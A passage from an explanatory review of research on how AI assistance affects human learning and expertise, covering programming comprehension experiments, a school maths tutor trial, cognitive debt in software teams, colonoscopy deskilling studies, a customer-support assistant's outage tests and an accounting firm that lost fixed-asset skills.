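| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
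| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Worked without AI | 26 | 25 | 67% |

The people who kept pasting their errors into the assistant learned the least and were the slowest, taking longer even than those without AI.

The most striking number in the table, 86%, comes from only two people. The seven who asked only about concepts are a slightly better guide, and they scored about the same as the engineers without AI. Careful use therefore seems to have preserved learning, with little sign of improving it. Even this is uncertain, because people chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start. Still, Caosun and Aral's assumption that any use of AI reduces learning looks too strong.

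### Finding faults in code one has written, generated or never seen

Engineers can use what they know about Trio in their next project. They also need to understand the program they have just delivered, because somebody will ask them to correct or extend it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this understanding of a specific program in 35 students, academics and professional developers.

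Each participant received three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice total. They wrote one program themselves, produced another with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of the remaining one. Which task was paired with which condition varied from person to person. This crossover design makes it possible to compare each person's results across the three conditions.

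The experimenter then planted small faults in all three programs, such as a plus changed to a minus or a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them without outside help. Nobody had told the participants about this test beforehand.

| Program | Planted changes found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
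| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants were about 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI, and they found about 11% more of the changes.

Each participant brought the same knowledge of Java to all three programs, so a difference in results between the programs has to come from what they learned while producing them. The result therefore doesn't measure whether the chat made anyone a worse programmer. Programming skill is separate from knowledge of a particular program. An expert who has just joined a firm doesn't yet know its software, and a hobbyist may know one program thoroughly but be unable to write another. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office who lets the system draft a refusal may decide claims as well as ever, yet struggle to defend that refusal when the claimant phones.

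Memory was part of what helped. Participants said they recognised 59% of the changes they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate remembering code from understanding it.

The advantage of self-written over generated code is also statistically uncertain. After adjustment for experience and other factors, participants needed 22% less time per change in their own code than in generated code, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly 40% less. The evidence for a gap between generated and unseen code is much stronger. People who had prompted the AI, judged its answers and fitted them together had evidently learned something about the resulting code, because they needed about half as much time per change in it as in a stranger's code.

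The chat cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 14 and a half, while the search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed 20% of the planted changes in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own. The higher miss rate might matter for an invoice system, though it hardly matters for a hobby project.

The screen recordings contain no obvious sign that participants used any of the ten saved minutes for checking. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". People who copied more of the AI's code, and more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault afterwards.

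### Coding agents compared with a chatbot that gives only hints

A coding agent edits a program's files itself and the programmer approves the changes, whereas a chatbot leaves the programmer to put the code into the program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a 25-square board. About half worked with an agent. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and would supply only a few generic lines at a time, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

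The agent users built a more accurate game in less time. Then each student answered questions that a second AI model had written about that student's code.

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
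| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Someone guessing between two snippets would be right half the time, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs. Employers don't often need people to do that, though. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to real maintenance work, and the groups did equally well at it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding the code. The gap in stating what a piece of code is for is probably the most worrying of the four.

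In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win, all using the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Agent users started from better code, which was associated with a gain of about 18 points out of 100, but they understood it less well, which was associated with a loss of about 20. The experimenters did not control how well each student understood the code, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

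The agent also hid differences in ability. Chatbot users who had scored higher on a web programming test beforehand built better games. Agent users' scores made no difference to their games but still predicted how well they understood the code. A manager could not have told from the finished games alone which agent users would be able to explain them.

Most prompts to the agent were near copies of the task instructions. Students who rephrased the instructions in technical terms understood their code better, as did those who approved the agent's changes one file at a time. The file-by-file reviewers averaged 78%, still below the chatbot users' average of about 84%, and they had known more about web programming to begin with. If this holds more widely, staff who carefully review an agent's work will gain only part of the understanding they would have gained by writing it themselves.

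The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One asked why they should learn all this when the AI could build it.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor in school mathematics

The largest of these experiments took place in a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades.

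The classes differed only in how they practised. Some used their books and notes. Others had an open chatbot built on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third set had a guided tutor built on the same model. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints but withhold the answer.

Pupils with books scored 28% during practice. Those with the open chatbot scored 14 points higher (a relative increase of 48%), and those with the guided tutor scored 36 points higher (127%). In the exam, pupils who had practised with books scored 32%. Those who had used the open chatbot scored about five points lower (a relative drop of 17%), and those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the book group. The five-point loss is much smaller than the 17-point loss in Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

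The open chatbot often gave wrong answers. In a working-paper version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem, and it was right 51% of the time. If the wrong answers had misled pupils, they should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for errors of reasoning, which were by far the more common kind, and only weak evidence of it for arithmetic errors. They conclude that pupils learned less mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working the problems through.

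That explanation suggests that the guided tutor did no harm because of its hints, but the tutor also had the correct solutions, and the experiment did not test the two separately. It more than doubled practice scores but produced no measurable gain in the exam, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have overestimated how much the tutor helped students learn.

The pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Open-chatbot users did not think they had learned less, and guided-tutor users thought they had done significantly better in the exam. The programmers judged themselves more accurately. In both Oertel and colleagues' and Balepur and colleagues' experiments, people who said they understood their code tended to understand it. Perhaps it is easier to judge whether you understand the code in front of you than whether you could solve a future problem.

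Workers may sometimes learn from AI help. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept some of their productivity gains when the assistant was unavailable. Tsipursky suggests that agents get practice with feedback when they adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and then take the next call, while a pupil who copies a solution gets neither practice nor feedback. No experiment has yet directly compared these two ways of using AI.

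### Cognitive debt in individuals and teams

Balepur's students could forget their game once they had handed it in, but a company has to keep its software running for years, and the people who maintain it may find that they know too little about it. Programmers call this cognitive debt, which *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about a piece of software and what they need to understand for their present or future work on it.

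The size of the debt therefore depends on both the work and the people. A team needs to understand very little about a prototype it will soon throw away, but a lot about a payments system. It can take on the debt deliberately to deliver sooner, but somebody then has to puzzle out the code before changing it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the debt led to only a half-minute delay and some missed faults, because each program was a single short function.

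*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) treats cognitive debt as a property of teams. Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught a course in which student teams built products quickly. By the eighth week, one team could hardly change anything without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, or technical debt. But when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They had not written down their reasons either. Storey calls this lack of recorded goals and reasons "intent debt". A team can lack both the understanding and the records even when its code is tidy.

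No one in a team has to understand everything. Suppose four developers each write a quarter of a program. Each understands only their own quarter, which does no harm as long as they know whom to ask about the rest. If each developer instead has an AI agent write their quarter and approves it without following how it works, each loses the understanding of one quarter, but the team loses the understanding of the whole program. An experiment that tests people one at a time would measure each developer's loss but not the team's.

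Storey distinguishes two ways of handing over mental work. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates a defined job, such as checking spelling, and keeps thinking about the rest. In cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, the person adopts the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that surrender raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, which may be why teams notice the debt so late. Storey looks for developers who avoid touching parts of the system, changes with unexpected results, newcomers who take unusually long to get started, and a team that worries about losing one particular person.

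Evidence from working teams is still mostly testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, the great majority of them articles by practitioners, and found repeated accounts of debt building up even when code works and passes its tests. In one, a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation because nobody understands the system any more. These accounts help show what the problem looks like, but they can't establish how common it is, since people with a complaint are more likely to write a blog post, and many of the posts responded to Storey's own.

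This poses a different problem for anyone who wants to challenge an AI system than when expertise moves from caseworkers to a software firm, because here the firm may not have the expertise either. If the developers of the benefits office's scoring system had agents write most of it, the ice-cream seller might win her appeal and the firm might agree to change the model, but nobody there might be able to predict what else the change would affect.

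Developers can ask an AI to explain unfamiliar code. If AI can also repair that code dependably, people need to understand less of it, and the debt shrinks by definition. Some practitioners already have AI quiz them on a change before they may accept it. But Storey worries about teams that generate the explanations along with the code and read neither. Someone also has to judge whether the repaired system does what the organisation wants, and a developer who has lost track of that will have trouble checking the AI's explanation.

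### Short sessions, small tasks and older models

All these experiments were brief. Shen and Tamkin's took about 75 minutes including the quiz, and Bastani and colleagues' took six hours over four sessions. The tests came straight after the work, so they don't show whether the AI users would have caught up by the following month, or whether the others would have forgotten Trio too. A small immediate loss could grow with every project or disappear once people get used to the tool.

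The participants also had little reason to care about the code afterwards. Earlier memory research described by Oertel and colleagues suggests that this matters. People who handed part of a task to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the loss almost vanished when they knew the test was coming. A developer who expects to be woken at night when the program fails might study generated code more closely than a student earning course credit. But Shen and Tamkin's engineers knew about their quiz and still did worse with AI.

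Experiments with small tasks probably understate how hard it is to understand a whole system, because anybody can reread a short function quickly. The samples are also small, and the results don't all agree. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 developers that found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. However, the developers who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain the code or apply what they knew elsewhere.

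These experiments used models well behind current ones. Bastani and colleagues used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Oertel and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own computer with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in their trials it failed one of the three tasks on all ten first attempts. A better model would raise the scores people get with AI, but its effect on learning is harder to predict. It might explain things more clearly, or it might leave users with no errors to work through, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that much of the learning comes from working through errors.

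*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies in universities, found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions or between shorter and longer studies. But the versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are both old, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The largest gap in these experiments is deskilling. They tested whether people learned something new, which bears on never-skilling, or whether they understood what they had just made. None took people who were already good at a job, had them use AI for months and measured their unaided performance before and after. A junior engineer who learns less about Trio in an afternoon differs from a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies, and evidence on whether such a doctor gets worse has to come from places where doctors already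 use AI.

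## Deployed systems measured with and without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths that might turn into cancer. AI software can watch the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals already count what each doctor finds, and they can switch the software off, so researchers can compare how experienced doctors perform unaided before and after they start using AI.

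The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, in a trial that switched the software on or off by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-free colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with AI-free colonoscopies from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

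Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral and got an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. The 95% interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

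The results with the AI switched on are harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined with AI. That rate was about three percentage points higher than without AI in the same months, but about three points lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it may have weakened the doctors' unaided work in the comparison groups. But both rates measured after the AI arrived would also have been lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

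### Explanations other than lost skill

The patients may have changed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The study adjusted for age and sex, but the researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. The first period was also in autumn and the second in winter.

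Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, raises two further problems with the paper. It does not make clear whether the trial had randomised all the later AI-free patients, and it omits withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurried would find less without having lost any skill.

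The fall was also very uneven. The counts in the paper give these AI-free detection rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few. Regression to the mean could also explain the fall in the average, but only if good months at some centres weren't offset by bad months at others, which is quite possible with only four centres.

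The drop was just as uneven across doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, and the men's drop was small enough to be chance. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few doctors, and most of the 19 did too few procedures to be judged individually.

The missed growths may not have been the most dangerous ones. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, though these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

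Some critics accept the fall but interpret it differently. In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This could be true, but the Polish data contain no sign that anything else improved. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), likewise classes the result as a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

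### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 procedures between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were novices who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

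| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The novices' gain while using AI is well supported, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (interval 1.11 to 1.84). The experienced doctors had no measurable gain. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The odds ratio was 1.03 for novices (0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). These last two ratios are not adjusted for differences between patients.

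Nearly all of the novices' apparent lasting gain of more than four points, to 36.3%, comes from a change in who did the procedures. The three novices with the lowest starting rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every novice had kept their original rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%.

This is mild evidence against deskilling, but it doesn't rule out never-skilling. The novices' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and one might expect doctors in training to improve over that time. Without a comparison group of novices who never used AI, we can't tell whether these doctors would otherwise have improved. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 procedures, so perhaps they wouldn't have.

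### Why the two studies may differ

Pedersen and colleagues point to timing as a possible explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the last phase came an average of about four months after the AI phase. A loss of skill that appears while doctors are using AI and fades within months of stopping would fit both results.

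Caosun and Aral's model gives a rough check on whether skill could change that fast. At their illustrative speed (κ = 0.3, a half-life of 2.3 years), a fully skilled worker who hands half the work to AI loses about 4% of their skill in three months. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If detection is proportional to skill, the doctors' skill would need a half-life of just under four months, which is within the range that Frigerio and colleagues cite for disuse. If doctors relearn equally quickly, they could have regained up to about half of the lost skill by the time Pedersen and colleagues looked for a loss.

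The Polish doctors may also have changed their habits without losing any ability. Both teams cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less actively on an AI-free day too, then return to normal once the marks are gone for good. Habit and lost skill would affect a patient examined on an AI-free day in the same way, but a reminder to keep searching might be enough to fix a habit, while lost skill needs retraining.

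The experienced Norwegians may not have relied much on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who largely ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so this group may be a weak test of what happens to people who depend on AI.

The studies also counted different things. Polish laboratories confirmed that each growth was an adenoma, and even the smallest adenoma counted. The Norwegian doctors estimated the size of each polyp themselves, and those under 5 mm did not count. If doctors who have grown used to AI mainly overlook very small growths, only the Polish measure would show it. The Polish researchers also excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up a quarter of the Norwegian novices' patients at the start but only 15% in the last phase.

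The fall in unaided detection in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in the patients could explain it. The Norwegian study makes a large, lasting loss among its experienced doctors unlikely, but its interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. It also provides no evidence about their unaided work while they were using AI. A true loss of four points would be compatible with both studies, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

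### Later colonoscopy research

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their detection without AI after AI was introduced. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill from AI. A recent review of bowel cancer detection, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, describes the studies of deskilling as inconsistent.

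In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) found that trainees using AI at an Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9% of patients, about the same as experts using AI (39.8%). Trainees in earlier years, without AI, detected them in 21.5%. Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI could allow training without constant direct supervision at an early stage. However, they measured the newer trainees only with AI, so the study doesn't show whether those trainees could work without it. A hospital that withdrew its supervisors because of these figures would remove the people who teach trainees to work without AI.

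### How a support tool copied its best agents

The strongest evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from the customer-support study that Crowston and Bolici described. The published version, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 agents and reports an average gain of 15% in problems solved per hour, slightly above the early draft's figure. The agents worked for a large American company that sells business software, and most were in the Philippines. They answered questions from small businesses in text chats that lasted about 40 minutes, and spent most of each chat working out what was wrong.

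An outside AI firm built the assistant on GPT-3, an early language model, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The firm trained the assistant on past chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

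This let the assistant pass on tacit knowledge. Top agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, so they spend less time solving the wrong problem. Managers had struggled to teach this. They held short weekly coaching sessions and often told agents to be faster without explaining how. The assistant suggested the question a good agent would probably ask next, when a weaker agent needed it.

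The AI firm could train only a few people at a time, so agents in the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had just received the assistant with agents who were still waiting. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive. New agents who had the assistant for their first two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

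High- and low-skilled agents also wrote more alike after they got the assistant. The similarity of their messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the low-skilled agents changed how they wrote. For comparison, a top agent's own messages from before and after getting the assistant scored 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the increase in similarity as suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also affect the wording.

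### What agents could do during outages

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used system outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether the agents had learned anything or merely relied on the assistant. The causes of the outages were unrelated to the agents' skill. In one case, a software engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could carry.

With the assistant working, agents finished chats about 10% to 15% faster than they had before they got it. During outages, they were still about 15% to 25% faster than before. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster than before when it failed, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. This is what one would expect if people learned gradually.

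Agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions in their first month were quicker when it was down, but those who had mostly ignored them were not, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learn by trying an unfamiliar reply and seeing how the customer reacts. However, the agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it may have been keener to improve anyway.

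The outage test has other weaknesses. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Oddly, agents appear to have gained more with the assistant broken than with it working, which may mean that the chats during outages were easier. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem, and a quick chat can end with a wrong answer. An outage of a few hours also can't show what agents would remember months after losing the tool.

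The test also measures only task skill. An agent who has learned to diagnose payroll problems faster hasn't necessarily learned to recognise when the assistant gives bad advice, so the company couldn't use these results to judge how well its agents could challenge the assistant's suggestions.

### What happened to the value of expertise

Before agents had the assistant, a customer could benefit from a top agent's habits only by reaching that agent. Afterwards, everyone with access to the assistant could use a version of those habits, and six months of experience gave an agent less of an advantage over a newcomer. The AI firm also had a model trained on those habits, which it could keep using after the agents left.

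The top agents got little in return. Their speed barely changed, they solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. They still followed more of the suggestions over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and managers warned that the company might raise its targets if too many people met them. If it did, top agents' old chats would have helped make their own bonuses harder to earn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay data, so they could not check whether this happened.

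In another respect, the top agents became more valuable, because the assistant needed their chats for further training. If they copy its suggestions, it will have fewer new solutions to learn from, which is the problem Cai modelled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's quality during the study, but they suggest that companies may need to pay people for the training data they produce. One manager said that some contact centres already had skilled agents review the suggestions and write better ones.

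In a later experiment, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave some support agents access to an assistant built on its own Qwen models (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). Weaker agents again gained the most. With the assistant, agents in the top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted a way of working that had served them well. This suggests that an expert's results can get worse straight away, before any skill has had time to fade.

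### When AI teaches and when it replaces practice

Experiments that take AI away after a single session also have mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. Those who lost their AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The harm was greatest among those who had asked for answers rather than hints, according to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to find the cause of a problem kept some of their advantage when they answered questions without it. The questions were about the case they had just worked on, so the result may reflect knowledge of that case more than a general skill.

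*When AI performs, what remains?* distinguishes between handing over a task and handing over the practice that builds skill. A support agent with a suggested reply still had to decide whether it fitted the customer's problem. In colonoscopy, the software detects growths, a task that makes up much of the doctor's skill.

Feedback probably matters too, as Tsipursky suggests. The support agents got it from the customer within the same chat, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. AI could in principle provide this feedback, but if the mark appears while the doctor is still looking, the doctor cannot know whether they would have spotted the adenoma alone. Doctors might learn more if the mark appeared only after they had inspected that stretch of bowel, though this would also slow the procedure.

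People also need to do enough of the work themselves. The support agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and in 30% to 40% of chats the assistant normally offered none, so they kept writing many of their own replies while learning from the assistant's. But unaided work may not be enough. If the fall in the number of adenomas the Polish doctors found was real, it happened even though they did almost half of their later procedures without AI.

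The gaps in GPT-3's help may therefore be part of why agents learned. A current model could draft nearly every reply, or deal with the customer alone. It might give better explanations to an agent who wanted to learn, but an agent who only approved its messages would get much less practice. Although the outage results are good evidence that workers can learn from an AI assistant, they only weakly suggest that workers will do so with the assistants companies now buy.

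The scoring system in the benefits office has little in common with the support assistant. A score of 22 doesn't show a recruit how a good caseworker would have handled the file. The recruit sees the score at the top of the file, before forming an opinion. If the recruit wrongly refuses the claim, nobody will say so unless the claimant objects. A recruit could work there for years and learn mainly which scores lead to a refusal.

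## Long-term case studies of where expertise went

The studies of colonoscopy and customer support measured what individuals could do without AI, but they don't explain why an organisation lets a skill lapse or who ends up with the knowledge. To find that out, researchers have followed organisations for months or years, watching people work and asking them about it.

Long-term fieldwork can trace how an organisation loses expertise, and it sometimes reveals something nobody had thought to measure, such as a new kind of job. It can't show how common these changes are, because researchers tend to write about places where something went wrong or looked odd, and a firm that has lost a skill has good reason to keep researchers out. The four cases here are an accounting firm, a hospital group, a police force and a team building a hiring system, and only the hospital study is recent.

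### An accounting firm that gave up its software

In November 2016, researchers were interviewing accountants at a Northern European firm about automation in general when three experienced people said they were struggling because the firm had withdrawn a program and they could no longer do its work by hand. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues reported the first findings in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), after 25 interviews with 16 people, the last in 2020.

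The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit in the study keeps the books of other companies. This includes tracking fixed assets such as buildings and lorries, whose cost a company spreads over several years. The accounts and the tax return follow different rules. If a client writes off €12,500 of a lorry's price in its accounts one year but €10,000 for tax, an accountant has to record the €2,500 difference and carry it forward. Over many assets and years, a missed difference becomes very hard to trace, and the accountant is legally responsible for the result.

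In 2008 the firm bought a program for this work. It applied coded tax rules and did not use AI. Accountants typed in what an asset had cost and how to write it off. The program calculated the rest, filled in a form that looked just like the tax office's own, and drafted answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The firm used it for seven years (over a decade, according to the 2018 paper), and the accountants remember it as practically flawless.

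Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened next as a loop. Fixed asset work is tedious. An accountant can practise until it becomes easy, which takes years, or hand it to the program, which helps at once. The program was so reliable that the accountants grew complacent and no longer followed what it did with the figures. They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one remembers tuning out during training sessions because the program already applied the new rules. They also sent its reports to the tax office unchecked, and if the office had a question, they pasted in the program's suggested answer. As their skill faded, the work became harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

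A second loop involved the managers. The firm had seen some of the danger and made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But it only encouraged the others to take those courses themselves, and it never tested what they knew. The work was getting done faster and with fewer errors, so managers saw no reason to be stricter.

The program also had a help function that showed how it had processed each asset, but the accountants hardly ever opened it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this function may have increased their reliance on the program, because people felt safe knowing that they could look up an explanation. Buyers of AI systems often ask for explanations of the output, and this case suggests that they should also ask whether anyone will read them.

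Nobody noticed the loss of expertise because the visible results were improving. The tax office had regularly queried unclear reports, but these queries almost stopped after the program arrived. Answering them had been the main occasion when accountants had to defend a figure. The accountants also felt that the knowledge was still available in the program. When the researchers asked whether this dependence had worried them at the time, one said there had been no danger because the program worked.

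In 2015 the firm's upper management replaced its accounting software with a single standard system, which had no function for fixed assets. The accountants could request features but didn't know what to ask for, because they didn't know everything the old program did. The people planning the new system left out the function that recorded the differences between accounts and tax, which they called a "luxury feature". Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. By then the accountant responsible for everyone's training had quit, unhappy with the decision, and the firm had to hire the old program's vendor to reconstruct the figures.

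At that point, the vendor knew the rules, how to apply them and how to repair the damage, while most of the accountants knew how to enter data into a program they no longer had. Of the four steps to correcting an error, the clients and the tax office had taken over noticing it, and the vendor had taken over showing what was wrong. The firm was lucky that the tax office applies its own rules to every return, whereas nobody outside the benefits office recalculates a claimant's score.

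The firm discovered on the same day that its accountants lacked manual skills for different reasons. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe one accountant who had done the work by hand before the program arrived but had forgotten how, and another who had never done it without the program. In the terms used earlier, the first was deskilled and the second never-skilled.

#### How the accountants recovered

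The accountants first worked out the old program's rules by comparing its past results for long-standing clients, which they could still open, with their own new calculations. They also read the program's manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret it. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent people to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote new manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. That is roughly the pace Caosun and Aral assume in their model, although nobody measured the accountants' skill.

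The accountants had several advantages that other organisations may lack. The vendor was still in business and willing to help. The head of the unit could do the work herself and was startled when an accountant explained a number by saying it came "from the report". Most importantly, the rules they had forgotten were written down in tax law. The benefits office's caseworkers would have a harder time, because much of what they know about judging a claim is tacit, and they could not extract a rulebook from a model trained on their old decisions.

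Losing the skill may not have been the mistake. The program did the job well for years, and the firm's only error was arguably to cancel it. The accountants more or less took this view and pleaded for the automation to come back, but their managers replied that accountants, not software, should have this knowledge. A firm can depend on a vendor and accept that the vendor may charge more, or it can pay to keep the skill, and either policy could have worked. This firm had in effect already chosen to depend on the program, but didn't know this when it cancelled it.

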